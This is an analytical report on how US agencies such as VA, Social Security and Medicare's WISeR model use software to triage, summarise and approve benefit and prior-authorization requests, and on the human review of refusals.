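For about a year, a manager's email largely determined whether these veterans would see a doctor. Software can apply the threshold more consistently, but someone still has to choose whether to require one reading or three. That choice is partly medical, and VA asked for a medical opinion on it only after the inspector general had found the errors.

### The memorandum that comes before the opinion

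Other claims lack evidence of cause. The PACT Act allows VA to presume that toxic exposure during military service caused certain diseases. For other conditions, a doctor usually has to say whether there is a link. The act requires VA to provide an examination and an opinion when a veteran's file contains some evidence of the condition and of a "toxic exposure risk activity", but not enough to grant the claim. That term is very broad and can cover contact with paint, fuel or industrial cleaners. Exceptions include physical injuries, mental disorders and conditions that VA has found to have no association with toxic exposure.

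Before requesting the opinion, an official often has to write a memorandum that records whether the veteran took part in such an activity, summarises the exposures for the doctor, and explains why the official did or did not order an examination. VA now uses machine learning to fill in part of it. According to Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing*, VA's press secretary said that completing a memorandum by hand takes 30 to 60 minutes.

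According to VA's 2025 inventory of its AI systems, as reported by Military Times, the software is 98.12 percent accurate, has handled more than 181,000 forms and has saved an estimated 54,581 hours. That is about 18 minutes saved per form, which by VA's estimates leaves staff with 12 to 42 minutes of work on each one.

The accuracy figure is harder to interpret. If VA counted whole forms, about 3,400 of them contained a mistake. If it counted individual answers, and each form had ten, about 17 percent of forms would contain at least one mistake, assuming mistakes occur independently. Officials may correct some of these mistakes before the doctor sees the forms.

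The press secretary told Nextgov/FCW that the software "does not make any decisions about the claims". It does not decide whether a veteran receives compensation, but its draft can affect whether the veteran gets an examination. If the draft leaves out an exposure and the official does not add it, the official may conclude that VA has no duty to obtain a medical opinion. If the official does request one, the doctor may answer from an incomplete history.

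Staff also make these mistakes on their own. VA OIG's *Better Controls Needed to Accurately Determine Decisions for Veterans' Nonpresumptive Conditions* (2025) examined 60 refusals from the summer of 2023. In 11 of them, officials failed to request a toxic-exposure examination and opinion that the law required. In six of those, the veteran did have an examination, but the official had not asked the doctor about toxic exposure. Officials also made four unnecessary requests, and in six cases they did not write a required memorandum.

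The inspector general estimated that 61 percent of such refusals contained at least one error, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 46 to 74 percent. Many were documentation errors that would not have changed the result. Staff complained that the guidance was hard to find, and VA's internal web page on the act had 43 links, one to an 82-page procedure.

In seven of the 11 cases with a missing request for a medical opinion, the veteran had not said that toxic exposure caused the condition, and the official had to recognise the possibility from the records. Software could help in such cases by searching every file for relevant service, so that the check would not depend on the veteran mentioning exposure or a busy official thinking of it.

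### What the examination adds

A referral improves a decision only if the examination is good. VA pays private companies to carry out many of its examinations, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, has found problems in how VA supervises them. *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony by GAO's chief scientist (Thomas, 2026), described breakdowns in VA's regular reviews of contracted examinations for complex claims. VA had also miscalculated the contractors' financial incentives and lacked feedback from the examiners.

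By July 2026 VA had acted on three of GAO's five recommendations. It still needed to regularly review examinations for complex claims and to recalculate the incentives it had paid since 2022. The reviews matter more for referrals, because officials are likely to depend most on the doctor's reasoning in complex claims.

Training is another weakness. VA OIG (2025) found that examiners had completed their general courses, but that both VA's own examiners and contractors' examiners sometimes gave opinions on toxic exposure before finishing the course on that subject. VA's own examiners did so in 29 of the 100 opinions sampled. An examiner who has not finished the course can still give a sound opinion, so the figure does not measure how many opinions were wrong.

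A rule can easily confirm that a report contains three blood pressure readings, but it is much harder to write one that detects a poor explanation of whether fuel vapour caused a lung disease. An official is supposed to send back a report that is incomplete or contradicts other evidence, but VA OIG found that officials sometimes did not do this on claims for conditions that the PACT Act presumes to be service-connected. In those cases the veteran attends an examination and waits for the report, and the official still decides the claim on weak evidence.

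### How Social Security divides the work with doctors

The Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits to people who cannot work, involves a doctor earlier. State agencies make the initial decisions on its behalf. A disability examiner, who is not a doctor, handles each claim, and a doctor on the state agency's team, called a medical consultant, normally works on it too.

The agency's manual describes these roles in *The Disability Determination Services Disability Examiner, Medical Consultant, and Psychological Consultant Team* (Social Security Administration, 2024). The disability examiner requests an examination if the available records are not enough for a decision. The medical consultant reviews such requests to check that the examination is necessary, suits the claimant's condition and will answer the question. The consultant can also suggest an alternative. VA's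 automatic orders have no equivalent check.

The referral matters a good deal to the claimant. If there is no medical evidence to evaluate and the claimant misses the examination without a good reason, the disability examiner can decide the claim without a doctor.

Social Security also uses a statistical model, but to set the order in which staff handle claims. The Social Security Administration's (2024) inventory of AI uses describes a model that scores new applications using data from millions of earlier application forms. It flags claims that are very likely to succeed and for which medical evidence is readily available. Staff handle those claims first, under a process called quick disability determinations, and the model does not grant any claims itself.

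For several years, however, selection by the model also affected who could approve a claim. Under a 2010 rule, the Social Security Administration let disability examiners approve quick-determination claims and "compassionate allowances" (a fast track for very serious conditions) without a medical consultant, provided the decision was fully favourable to the claimant. The agency renewed this authority several times and announced the last renewal, which ended on 28 December 2018, in its *Extension of the Expiration Date for State Disability Examiner Authority*. Some copies of the regulation *Making disability determinations* still include the old exception, so it is easy to mistake for current law.

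Under the Social Security Administration's manual, updated in April 2026, a medical or psychological consultant must generally sign the medical assessment form, though a disability examiner may help complete it (Social Security Administration, 2026).

The Social Security Administration's *Temporary Instructions* make a large exception from 17 January 2025 to 16 January 2027, allowing experienced disability examiners to grant some claims without a consultant's signature. The claim must be an adult's first application, and the decision must be fully favourable and rest on physical conditions alone. The examiner needs at least 12 months' experience of deciding such claims and a supervisor's endorsement, and can still consult a doctor. The exception does not cover reconsiderations or reviews of people who already receive benefits.

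The agency introduced the exception because it had more than 1.12 million initial claims waiting and too few consultants. The law requires the agency to make "every reasonable effort" to have a doctor review the medical evidence, so each state has to document its attempts to recruit, such as advertising and raising pay where it can.

The current exception depends on the official's experience and the type of claim, not on the model. Before 2019, a high score could put a claim on a track where a single official was allowed to grant it. Now an experienced disability examiner can grant a physical claim that the model never selected, but a claim based on a mental illness still needs a consultant's signature even if the model ranks it highly.

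Faster access to records may reduce referrals. Robles (2026) reported in *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing* in August that the agency could obtain complete, structured medical records for claimants within seconds or minutes. The agency also has a tool for analysing the language of medical records, and the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes federal funding to improve it. These systems can prevent an examination that an official would have requested only because a hospital was slow to reply, but they do not help a claimant whose doctors never recorded the relevant measurement.

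VA also plans to extend Automated Decision Support to more conditions, and early in 2026 it was developing a tool called AICES to index medical and service records. According to Nextgov/FCW, VA expects AICES to reduce unnecessary in-person examinations by making more use of existing clinical evidence. The test of whether that evidence is sufficient would then matter more, because setting the threshold too low would save money but leave some veterans without an examination they need.

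### Who notices a needless or missing examination?

A needless examination leaves an order, a report and a bill, which an auditor can compare with the file. VA OIG (2024) estimated that unwarranted examinations and opinions cost VA $1.4 million over six months in 2023, counting only claims for presumptive conditions that VA had correctly refused. The veteran loses time but may not realise that the appointment was unnecessary. One veteran told VA that a pallet had fallen on his shoulder in Afghanistan, and staff requested an examination and an opinion on toxic exposure, even though physical injuries are an exception to the rule. He might well have thought VA was being thorough.

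A missing examination is harder to notice. VA OIG describes a veteran who claimed in July 2023 that exposure to Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, had caused a prostate condition. VA refused the claim a week later without asking for the required opinion. The veteran knew about the refusal, but to challenge it effectively he needed to know that VA owed him an examination. In 24 of the 60 refusals sampled, the decision did not discuss toxic exposure at all, so the letters would have given those veterans little help.

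A veteran who disagrees with a decision can ask for a higher-level review, in which a senior official reviews the same evidence. If an examination is missing, the senior official must send the claim back so that staff can obtain it. In four of the sampled reviews, the senior official should have done this but did not.

When a missing examination leads to a grant, the veteran has even less reason to object. The agency loses money if the rating is too high, and if it is too low, the veteran may be content with an increase that should have been larger. Only a later check by the agency is likely to find the mistake.

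VA divides that check between two groups. Its ordinary quality reviewers examine individual officials' work, and a separate team reviews the software's actions. For the hypertension project, the ordinary reviews covered only three of the 183 decisions and found no errors. Even if 27 percent of the decisions were wrong, as in the inspector general's sample, a random selection of three would have had about a 39 percent chance of containing no errors.

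## Why may software approve more freely than it may refuse?

In many health programmes, as with VA death benefits, software may grant approval automatically, but only a person may issue an adverse decision. According to MACPAC, by December 2025 six US states had passed laws requiring a person to review every adverse decision a commercial health plan makes on prior authorization.

Letting software approve requests but not refuse them works only if the agency defines refusal broadly enough to include partial approvals. A health plan that approves ten sessions of physiotherapy when the doctor asked for twenty has refused half the request. Under the federal rules for Medicaid managed care, in which states pay private plans to provide coverage, a partial approval is an adverse decision. Software that may only approve must therefore approve the whole request or pass it to a person.

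### What is different about a refusal

A wrong approval usually costs the agency money, while a wrong refusal can leave a sick person without treatment or a poor person without income. The agency can absorb a loss more easily than they can. Under the threshold calculation for stopping a case, more harmful errors justify more review, so it makes sense to check likely refusals more carefully than likely approvals. The argument is strongest for cash benefits, because in medicine a wrong approval can also hurt the patient by leading to an unnecessary operation.

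Refusals also need better reasons than approvals, because people must understand a refusal to challenge it but seldom need to know why a request was approved. Medicaid managed care plans have to tell patients why they refused a request and, if asked, supply the medical criteria they used. MACPAC adds that a refusal should reflect the patient's own needs, which population models can't predict by themselves. Even if a model is right that most patients leave a nursing home ten days after a hip fracture, that doesn't explain why an 84-year-old who still can't climb her own stairs has to leave then.

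The third reason is that people rarely appeal an approval, because it gives them no grievance. Automatic approvals therefore carry little legal risk for an agency, but they can be wrong, so they still need quality review afterwards.

The right to appeal makes an automated refusal less dangerous only if people use it, and few do. "It's so rare that people appeal," Dennis Heaphy, a member of the Medicaid commission, said at its May 2026 meeting, according to Healthcare Dive. If most wrongly refused patients never appeal, a check has to come before the refusal goes out.

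### How Medicare's WISeR model handles a request

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. Its original form, in which the government pays doctors directly, has required advance permission for only a few services. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, extended that requirement through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), six technology companies each review requests in one state for services such as skin substitutes for wounds, electrical nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. The model will run until the end of 2031.

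The doctor, hospital or supplier can send the request to the company directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims. They can also treat the patient first, in which case the regional contractor holds the claim while the company reviews the medical records. The health department calls the model voluntary. According to Medical Economics (2026), GAO replied that doctors' participation "is largely involuntary" because they can choose only between the two kinds of review.

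The company first checks that the patient and the service fall within the model. It then compares the medical records with Medicare's existing coverage rules, using what the guide calls "enhanced technology" together with clinicians. The guide does not specify how much of this work software should do. Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, told doctors it had tuned AI to find specific information in patients' charts, according to slides in the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026).

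If the request meets the rules, the company approves it for 120 days. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* calls for "auto-approvals" wherever possible. If the request appears to fail, a licensed clinician must review it before the company can refuse it on medical grounds. When it announced the model, CMS (2025) promised that clinicians, "not machines", would make these final decisions. The company has three days to answer, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty.

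The doctor cannot appeal this refusal directly. To reach Medicare's appeals system, the doctor has to provide the treatment anyway, submit a claim and wait for Medicare to deny it. Before the treatment, the doctor must warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay. A patient who can't risk the bill is likely to go without the treatment, and then there is no denied claim to appeal.

### Do the companies earn more by refusing?

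Medicare's regional contractors normally recover the cost of their reviews, as GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains. The WISeR companies instead earn a share of the spending they avert. For each refusal that qualifies, CMS starts with the average amount Medicare pays for that service in the area. It then applies a discount equal to the share of claims that Medicare refused on medical grounds in 2025, because the company cannot take credit for savings that predate the model. The payment is

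average cost × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

A company's quality multiplier is 100 percent if it earns at least 85 percent of the available quality points, 95 percent if it earns 60 to 84 percent, and 90 percent if it earns less than 60 percent. If a procedure costs $8,000 on average and the discount is 10 percent, a company with a top score earns $1,800 for a refusal, and one with the worst score earns $1,620. Neither earns anything for an approval.

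CMS defends this design in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. A company receives only one payment per patient for a given service, however many times the doctor resubmits the request, and it pays for every review. It loses the payment if it later approves a resubmission or if the patient or doctor wins an appeal. These rules discourage a company from refusing a request that the doctor is likely to pursue. They have much less effect when the doctor or patient gives up, because an uncontested refusal earns the same payment whether it was right or wrong.

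CMS also relies on clinicians and audits. The company supplies the clinicians, so their review does not remove its financial interest in the result. CMS's own audits are more independent and feed into the quality score, but the score changes the payment only slightly. If a company earning full payment on 10,000 refusals became less careful and fell into the middle band, 527 extra refusals would make up the lost income, since 10,527 × 0.95 is about 10,000. Even in the lowest band, 1,112 would be enough. These figures leave out the cost of handling the extra refusals and assume that nobody overturns them.

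As a stronger deterrent, CMS can withhold payment altogether or remove a company from the model, but this works only if CMS finds the wrongful refusals and is willing to act.

CMS has a reasonable case for reviewing these services. It says that it chose a narrow list with a history of fraud or overuse, that the coverage rules have not changed, and that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection. Its notice announcing the model, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (Federal Register, 2025), also cites evidence that earlier prior authorization reduced spending, and that a programme for routine ambulance journeys did not harm access to care. But the regional contractors who carried out those earlier reviews had no share in the savings, so the evidence supports prior authorization for some services but does not test the new way of paying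 for it.

### What the WISeR records show

Much of what outsiders know about the model comes from a lawsuit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed against CMS in March 2026 to obtain the agency's records. In September, EFF published roughly 1,000 pages of records, which Cohen (2026) introduced in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. EFF found that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days.

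*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages of records on 27 October, including letters from CMS to four of the six companies and some replies. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson) described the contents.

| Company and state | What CMS raised in early 2026 | The company's reply |
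|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | It took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients by late February | It blamed a late start and technical faults, which it said had not affected clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and its refusals raised questions about whether it was following the guidance | None in the release |
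| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal missed a deadline that CMS had already extended by a month | None in the release |

Most of these failures were in delivering decisions. A rule that only clinicians may refuse doesn't help a patient whose approval sits unsent for three weeks. According to Hanson, the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals in April, and they reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. On a feedback form about Innovaccer, one respondent described three patients crying at the bedside as they waited for an answer about a spinal procedure. People with bad experiences are more likely to fill in such forms, so the comments can't establish how often delays caused pain.

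CMS continued to act on the delays. *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a September note from the law firm Parker Poe, reported that CMS had required a corrective plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit.

Innovaccer's figures look different from Virtix's. In August it told Ohio doctors that it had logged 45,000 cases since May and was approving about 80 percent. It had also dismissed about 22 percent and was waiting for medical records on about 15 percent. These shares add up to more than 100, so the 80 percent probably applies only to cases the company had decided on their merits. If so, it had approved about half of all logged cases and refused about 13 percent.

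The gap between the two states could reflect stricter reviewing in Washington, but the companies also handle different mixes of services, and the figures cover different months. CMS doubted Virtix's refusals enough to ask for an explanation. In a June 2026 letter, members of Congress complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data on the model (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). Without such data, outsiders cannot calculate an overall approval rate, and even a refusal rate would not show how many refusals were wrong. As Hanson noted, CMS's letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed.

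Ohio also offers an unusual example of the asymmetric design. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that it had not finished or fully tested its software. CMS kept the start date, and the company said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. It called this "the only path available", according to EFF. Approving everything gave up the savings the model was meant to produce, but the company could not review requests properly, and refusing them all would have been unacceptable.

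### Refusals that no clinician sees

The clinician requirement covers medical refusals. A WISeR company can also dismiss a request without medical review, for example because the patient's Medicare number is missing or the doctor has sent the same request twice. Some dismissals are harmless because the service needed no permission and the doctor can go ahead. Others require the doctor to start again with a new form while the patient waits.

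Missing a deadline can be worse. If a doctor treats first and then does not send the records within 45 days of the company's request, the regional contractor denies the claim. Innovaccer reported high volumes of returned mail in this process. A doctor who never received the request could lose payment for a treatment that met all of Medicare's medical rules.

Refusals for administrative reasons can be wrong, even though they seem safer to automate because they look like matters of fact, such as whether a form has a number on it. VA's burial software also applied what looked like a simple test, and it wrongly refused thousands of families after a change in the law. An agency that lets software refuse for administrative reasons needs a quick way to reopen the case, and it should count those refusals separately so that an increase is easy to notice.

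### The Medicaid commission's recommendations

In June 2026 MACPAC recommended that a person with appropriate expertise authorise every refusal of Medicaid treatment on medical grounds, including partial refusals. The regulation for managed care already requires "an individual" with such expertise to make these decisions. That wording implies a human, but the regulation doesn't mention automation, and the people the commission interviewed did not consider it clear guidance. The commission wants CMS to state that software alone may not refuse treatment and that each refusal must be based on the patient's individual needs.

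Medicaid programmes in which the state pays doctors directly have no equivalent requirement, so the commission recommended changing the regulation itself for them. It also recommended that CMS explain how states can use their existing inspections and annual reports to monitor automation, and that states require plans in their contracts to disclose how they use it.

The main recommendation has wide support but limited evidence. The commission had reports of faulty software, including the coding error that led to many denials in one state, and research on how unrepresentative data can bias medical AI. It had no data on how automation affects refusals in Medicaid, and it cited a 2026 review that found no study comparing refusal rates, or wrongful refusal rates, with and without automation. States and plans supported human review as a safeguard, but most already practised it, so the recommendation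 would require little change from them. The Congressional Budget Office expected no effect on direct federal spending on Medicaid.

Some interviewees objected to federal rules on automation more generally. One state feared having to rebuild an oversight system it already had, and another warned against a single approach for states of very different sizes. Others complained that a loose definition of AI could extend burdensome requirements to simple if-then rules that programmes have used for years. A health plan argued that regulation might block tools that shorten approval times.

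These concerns about badly drafted rules are reasonable, but they barely apply to the requirement that a person authorise refusals. Software could still approve requests as quickly as before, and the commission suggested that CMS say so explicitly. The objection about definitions is even weaker here, because a wrongful refusal does the same harm whether a simple rule or a complex model produced it. Enforcement is a more serious problem. States told the commission that they might notice a plan's automation only if its refusal rate changed sharply, so a plan could nominally satisfy the rule with very brief human reviews.

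### Is it a disadvantage to miss the fast group?

Once software approves some applicants immediately, the rest wait longer by comparison. Whether they are worse off than before depends largely on how the agency uses the staff time it saves.

If an office receives 1,000 visa applications and its officials can decide 50 a day, the last applicant waits 20 working days. If software approves 600 at once, officials can finish the other 400 in eight days, and everyone gains. The remaining applications are probably harder, but even if each takes twice as long, the last applicant waits only 16 days. If the office also cuts its staff by half, that wait rises to 32 days, so the office saves money by making the applicants whom the software did not approve wait longer.

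The slower group may also include people whose cases are good but harder for software to read. A state representative told MACPAC that people on Medicaid may have a smaller digital trail than other patients, such as fewer electronic health records. Software that approves only when it finds complete electronic evidence would then send more of them to a reviewer. They would wait longer for a reason unrelated to their medical needs, even though nobody had refused them anything.

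WISeR's exemption scheme raises a similar issue for doctors. A company must exempt doctors from review if they submit at least ten requests in an assessment period of up to a year and at least 90 percent are approved, though the company may set a lower percentage. A doctor who submits only eight requests doesn't qualify, even if all are approved. The test is also less reliable for doctors who submit few requests. A doctor whose requests succeed 95 percent of the time in the long run would miss the 90 percent mark by chance in about 9 percent of periods with ten requests, but in only about 1 percent of periods with a hundred. Patients of small practices are therefore more likely to face a review, even when their doctors are just as careful.

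CMS expected the first exemptions to begin in July 2026, but Innovaccer said in its August slides that its own scheme would start in early 2027. Doctors in Ohio with excellent records were therefore still waiting like everyone else.

### How approve-only software still affects refusals

Critics of the design argue that software can influence refusals without issuing any. Reviewing officials know they see only the cases that the software did not approve, so they may start to treat referral itself as a sign that something is wrong with a case.

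A rising refusal rate among officials is not by itself evidence of harm. Suppose 800 of 1,000 requests meet the rules, and the software approves 600 of these and no invalid ones. Officials then receive 200 valid requests and 200 invalid ones. If they decide every case correctly, they refuse half of the requests they see, compared with a fifth before automation, but the total number of refusals is still 200.

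Suppose officials used to refuse 5 percent of valid requests by mistake, or 40 of the 800. If they keep the same error rate on the 200 valid requests that still reach them, they wrongly refuse ten people, 30 fewer than before. The new system would wrongly refuse more people than the old one only if officials became suspicious enough to raise their error rate above 20 percent.

But this follows only if officials' earlier mistakes were spread evenly across cases. They may all have fallen on the 200 harder cases, for example because those patients had incomplete records. In that case, the error rate on this group was already 20 percent, the software has prevented no wrongful refusals, and any added suspicion leads to more of them. To judge the objection, an agency would need to compare decisions on the same kind of difficult case before and after automation, because an overall error rate could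 hide the damage.

Officials have some reason to become more suspicious of a request when the software passes it on. In the example, such a request has a 50 percent chance of being invalid, compared with 20 percent for requests in general. The mistake is to count the same evidence twice. If the software stopped because a test result was missing, and the official also notices that it is missing, there is still only one problem. If the software stopped because it could not read a fax, that is not evidence about the patient's need for treatment. Officials can avoid some of this error if they can see why the software stopped.

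Evidence from private insurance gives the objection some support, although it does not settle the cause. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined private plans that offer an alternative to original Medicare. One insurer, UnitedHealthcare, tested an "auto authorization model" in early 2021. According to the minutes of an internal meeting, reviews were faster but the refusal rate rose, because the original reviewers had missed evidence against approval. If that explanation is right, some of the extra refusals may have been correct under the plan's criteria, but the staff report does not establish how many.

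UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its process. Other changes in those years could have contributed. The subcommittee's staff said the figures were troubling whether software or human discretion was responsible. They also warned that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to follow the software even if it can only approve requests.

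The report's account of CVS, another insurer, shows another way that approval software can lead to refusals. CVS tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests that the company thought it should refuse. An insurer in that position can make the software stricter, so that more requests go to reviewers who may refuse them. A person still makes every decision to refuse, but the insurer has increased the number of patients who face one.

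WISeR companies have a similar choice. In the earlier example, a company earned $1,800 for each lasting refusal. If a clinician's review costs $90, approving a request automatically saves that amount but gives up any chance of the $1,800. The company therefore gains on average by sending a request to a clinician whenever the chance of a lasting refusal is above 5 percent. Both figures are invented, and CMS wants companies to approve automatically where they can, but a company paid only for refusals has a reason to let its software approve less.

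CMS could reduce that incentive by paying the same fee for every correct decision. An agency can also send officials a random share of the cases its software was about to approve, unmarked and mixed with the cases the software stopped, so that officials can no longer assume every case they review has a problem.

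## What changes when software prepares the evidence or drafts the decision?

Before an official decides a case, software may have listed the evidence, proposed a result or written the whole decision. The official has the same legal power in each situation, but disagreeing with the software takes more work in some than in others.

In Frank Holt's knee claim, an official who receives only a summary sees the 40-degree measurement and works out the grade. The summary may omit something, but it doesn't propose a grade. If the software also proposes "lowest grade", the official can accept it with a click, but has to find out which facts produced it before rejecting it. If the software has drafted Holt's letter too, an official who wants to give him a higher grade must also replace the letter's findings and reasons.

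| What the software supplies | What the official must read to disagree | What disagreement takes |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the evidence | Any records that the summary may have missed or misread | A search of the file, though the official writes the decision either way |
| A proposed result | The same records, plus the facts and the rule behind the result | A different result, and perhaps a note explaining the departure |
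| A full draft with reasons | The same records, the law cited, and each finding that supports the result | New findings and reasons, which can be close to writing the decision from scratch |

The official has to read nearly as much in every row of the table. The rows differ more in how much easier it is to agree than to disagree. An official given a summary has to write the decision either way, while an official who agrees with a full draft only has to sign it.

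### What VA's evidence sheets left out

VA's Automated Decision Support, which checks whether a veteran's file contains enough medical evidence, also compiles that evidence into a summary sheet. The first version listed blood pressure readings and the drugs prescribed for hypertension. VA originally wanted the sheet to contain everything an official needed to decide the claim. After testing began in December 2021, VA concluded that the technology could not produce a complete summary and came to treat the sheet as a guide to finding evidence.

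VA OIG reviewed the sheets for two samples of 30 claims. It found inaccurate or unreliable information in 11 sheets from the project's first five months and in 17 from the following June to September. VA's project leaders had encouraged VA OIG to look at later claims because they had changed the search rules. With samples this small, the increase could be due to chance, but the rule changes had clearly not solved the problem.

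Some sheets omitted readings or current medicines, and others listed the same evidence twice. One dated a reading 1 January 1902, although the veteran was born in 1959, and listed several blood oxygen levels as blood pressure. An official would probably notice that date, but a smaller error could do more harm. Officials rely on readings from the year before the claim, and a date that is wrong by a few months can move a reading into or out of that year.

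The sheets also gave blood pressure readings without the circumstances in which they were taken. A reading taken in an emergency room may be high because the patient is in pain, so it is weak evidence of the patient's usual blood pressure. The official had to open the medical note to find out what had happened.

VA attributed many of the defects to the difficulty of extracting information from typed and handwritten documents. The software also had no access to the separate viewer that officials use to see records from the Defense Department and from outside clinics that treat veterans.

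Each sheet therefore carried a warning that it did not cover every source and that the official had to check the others manually. Officials told the inspector general's team that the sheet was less helpful than they had expected because they had to verify it. They also said officials might decide a claim from the sheet alone, despite the warning. Checking reduces the time the sheet saves, but an official who skips it may miss evidence.

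In its reply, VA quoted a more specific note, which directs officials to a table of relevant documents the software could not review. The note is more useful than a general warning because officials can see which documents to open, but it does not help when the software misread a document.

VA reported that hypertension claims took 25.1 days with automation and 61.3 days without it. But a VA official acknowledged that staff might have been giving the automated claims priority, in which case some of the difference would disappear once most claims were automated.

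### How a summary can favour one result

One veteran in the sample wanted a higher rating for hypertension. The sheet listed two blood pressure readings, one of which was high enough for the increase. A third reading from the same day, which was too low, was in VA's treatment records but missing from the sheet. The official appears to have relied on the two listed readings and granted the increase. The rating depends on the most common level, and two of the three readings were too low.

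The sheet did not propose a rating, but the missing number turned a clear result into a tie. If two of three readings are low and software drops one at random, there is a two-thirds chance that it drops a low one and leaves the official with one low reading and one higher one.

VA OIG attributed most of the wrong decisions in its sample to unclear guidance about how much evidence was enough. This example therefore shows that a defective sheet can change a result, but not how often that happens.

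Omissions may also follow a pattern. If software cannot search the records of outside clinics, its summaries will be less complete for veterans treated there. If a veteran's worst readings are in those records, the summary will make the condition look milder than it is.

The labels in a summary can also influence the official. At a House hearing in April 2026, Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, described how the software checks requirements such as whether a Navy veteran served within 12 nautical miles of certain areas. According to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*, Devlin said employees see "this has been satisfied" on their screens. She also said the software "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim".

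When software marks a requirement as "satisfied," that is a conclusion about one part of the claim, though not about the claim as a whole. If a claim has four requirements and the software marks three as satisfied, the official is likely to concentrate on the fourth. If the fourth is unmarked only because the software failed to find a record, the missing mark may look like a weakness in the claim.

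### VA's fixes and the complaints in 2026

In November 2022 VA added a function to give officials more context for the readings, but the examples it showed the inspector general's team still left out the circumstances in which staff had taken the readings. A contractor then found errors in all 37 sheets it checked. VA adopted a plan in December 2022 to test the software in stages and reported that its new quality team's early findings had led to several fixes.

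VA told The War Horse in 2026 that it had made "multiple enhancements". The inspector general signed off on VA's progress on the recommendations in December 2025, but that does not show what proportion of current sheets contain errors. Devlin estimated that VA updates the software every six to eight weeks, so the defect rates from 2022 may no longer apply.

Complaints about the software continued. Derek Debus, a lawyer for veterans, told The War Horse that his staff check whether it has overlooked evidence in their clients' claims. Jason Anderson, the former rating official who called the system "hit or miss", said he didn't know whether it had improved quality. In July, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reported that VA employees had told Representative Nikki Budzinski that claims technologies were producing incorrect information.

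At the April hearing, Representative Maxine Dexter said that people in her district who help veterans file claims had the impression that errors were increasing. She also submitted a document, which she said cited Google to explain a veteran's employability and then quoted text that appeared to be AI-generated. VA's evidence tool compiles records and does not draft reasons, so such a passage would probably have come from somewhere else.

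VA's accuracy figures do not settle whether the tool helps. Devlin cited an accuracy rate of over 94 percent, while Representative Tim Kennedy pointed out that only 83.31 percent of whole claims were correct. Both figures can be right, because a claim often covers several issues and one mistake makes the whole claim wrong. If a claim has three issues, and each has an independent 94 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all three are correct is

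0.94³ ≈ 0.83.

Neither figure isolates the effect of the software. According to The War Horse, the accuracy rate was close to 97 percent in the spring of 2022, and VA's spokesman said it had fallen to 90 percent by the end of the Biden administration. VA had hired more than 10,000 claims processors in the meantime, and many needed training. VA was extending the tool to more conditions both while accuracy fell and while it recovered.

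### A proposed rating, and the cost of departing from it

VA has considered going beyond summaries. The inventory of AI programs it released in December 2025 included Smart Ratings Recommendation, which would propose a disability rating for a claims processor to review and approve. VA spokesman Peter Kasperowicz told The War Horse, for a report published in May 2026, that the project was "paused indefinitely" and had no release date.

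The quoted statement did not include a reason for stopping at summaries, but there is a practical argument for it. Paul Shute, who used to direct VA's benefits automation, told the outlet that most of a claim's waiting time went on gathering and understanding the evidence and then issuing a decision, and that making the decision was one of the quickest parts. If that is right, a reliable summary could save more time than a proposed rating. It also leaves the official to form the first view of the evidence.

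An official who receives only a proposed rating can't tell whether the software counted an emergency room reading as typical or missed a reading. To disagree with confidence, the official has to find the readings and redo the evaluation. The software could make this much easier by showing each reading it used, with a link to the original page, and the rule it applied.

Software may also prepare the medical evidence that a rating depends on. Representative Jack Bergman said at an April hearing that since August 2025 VA had been piloting a program that fills out disability questionnaires from veterans' medical records, reducing the need for doctor visits. VA's website listed a similar program as not yet deployed. A completed questionnaire may look like the result of an examination, so an official would need to know which answers came from a doctor and which the software took from old records.

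Officials can also find it harder to disagree with the software if they have to justify doing so. Caseworkers in a Dutch city use a tool called Avola to help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies welfare law through coded rules, which legal experts check against the law. According to the city's public register of algorithms, the caseworker makes the final decision.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied the tool with eight people from the city, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups. One participant, a legal adviser at a civil society organisation, noted that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. Perhaps they were short of time and had to write a report justifying any departure from Avola, which quality staff would then check. The study included no caseworkers, so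 this is a plausible concern and not a finding about how the office works.

Requiring caseworkers to explain overrides discourages arbitrary decisions, and the explanations can reveal a faulty rule. But if caseworkers can agree with the software without explanation, agreeing will take less effort than overriding. An agency could reduce this imbalance by asking for a short reason in both cases, or for reasons in a random sample of agreements.

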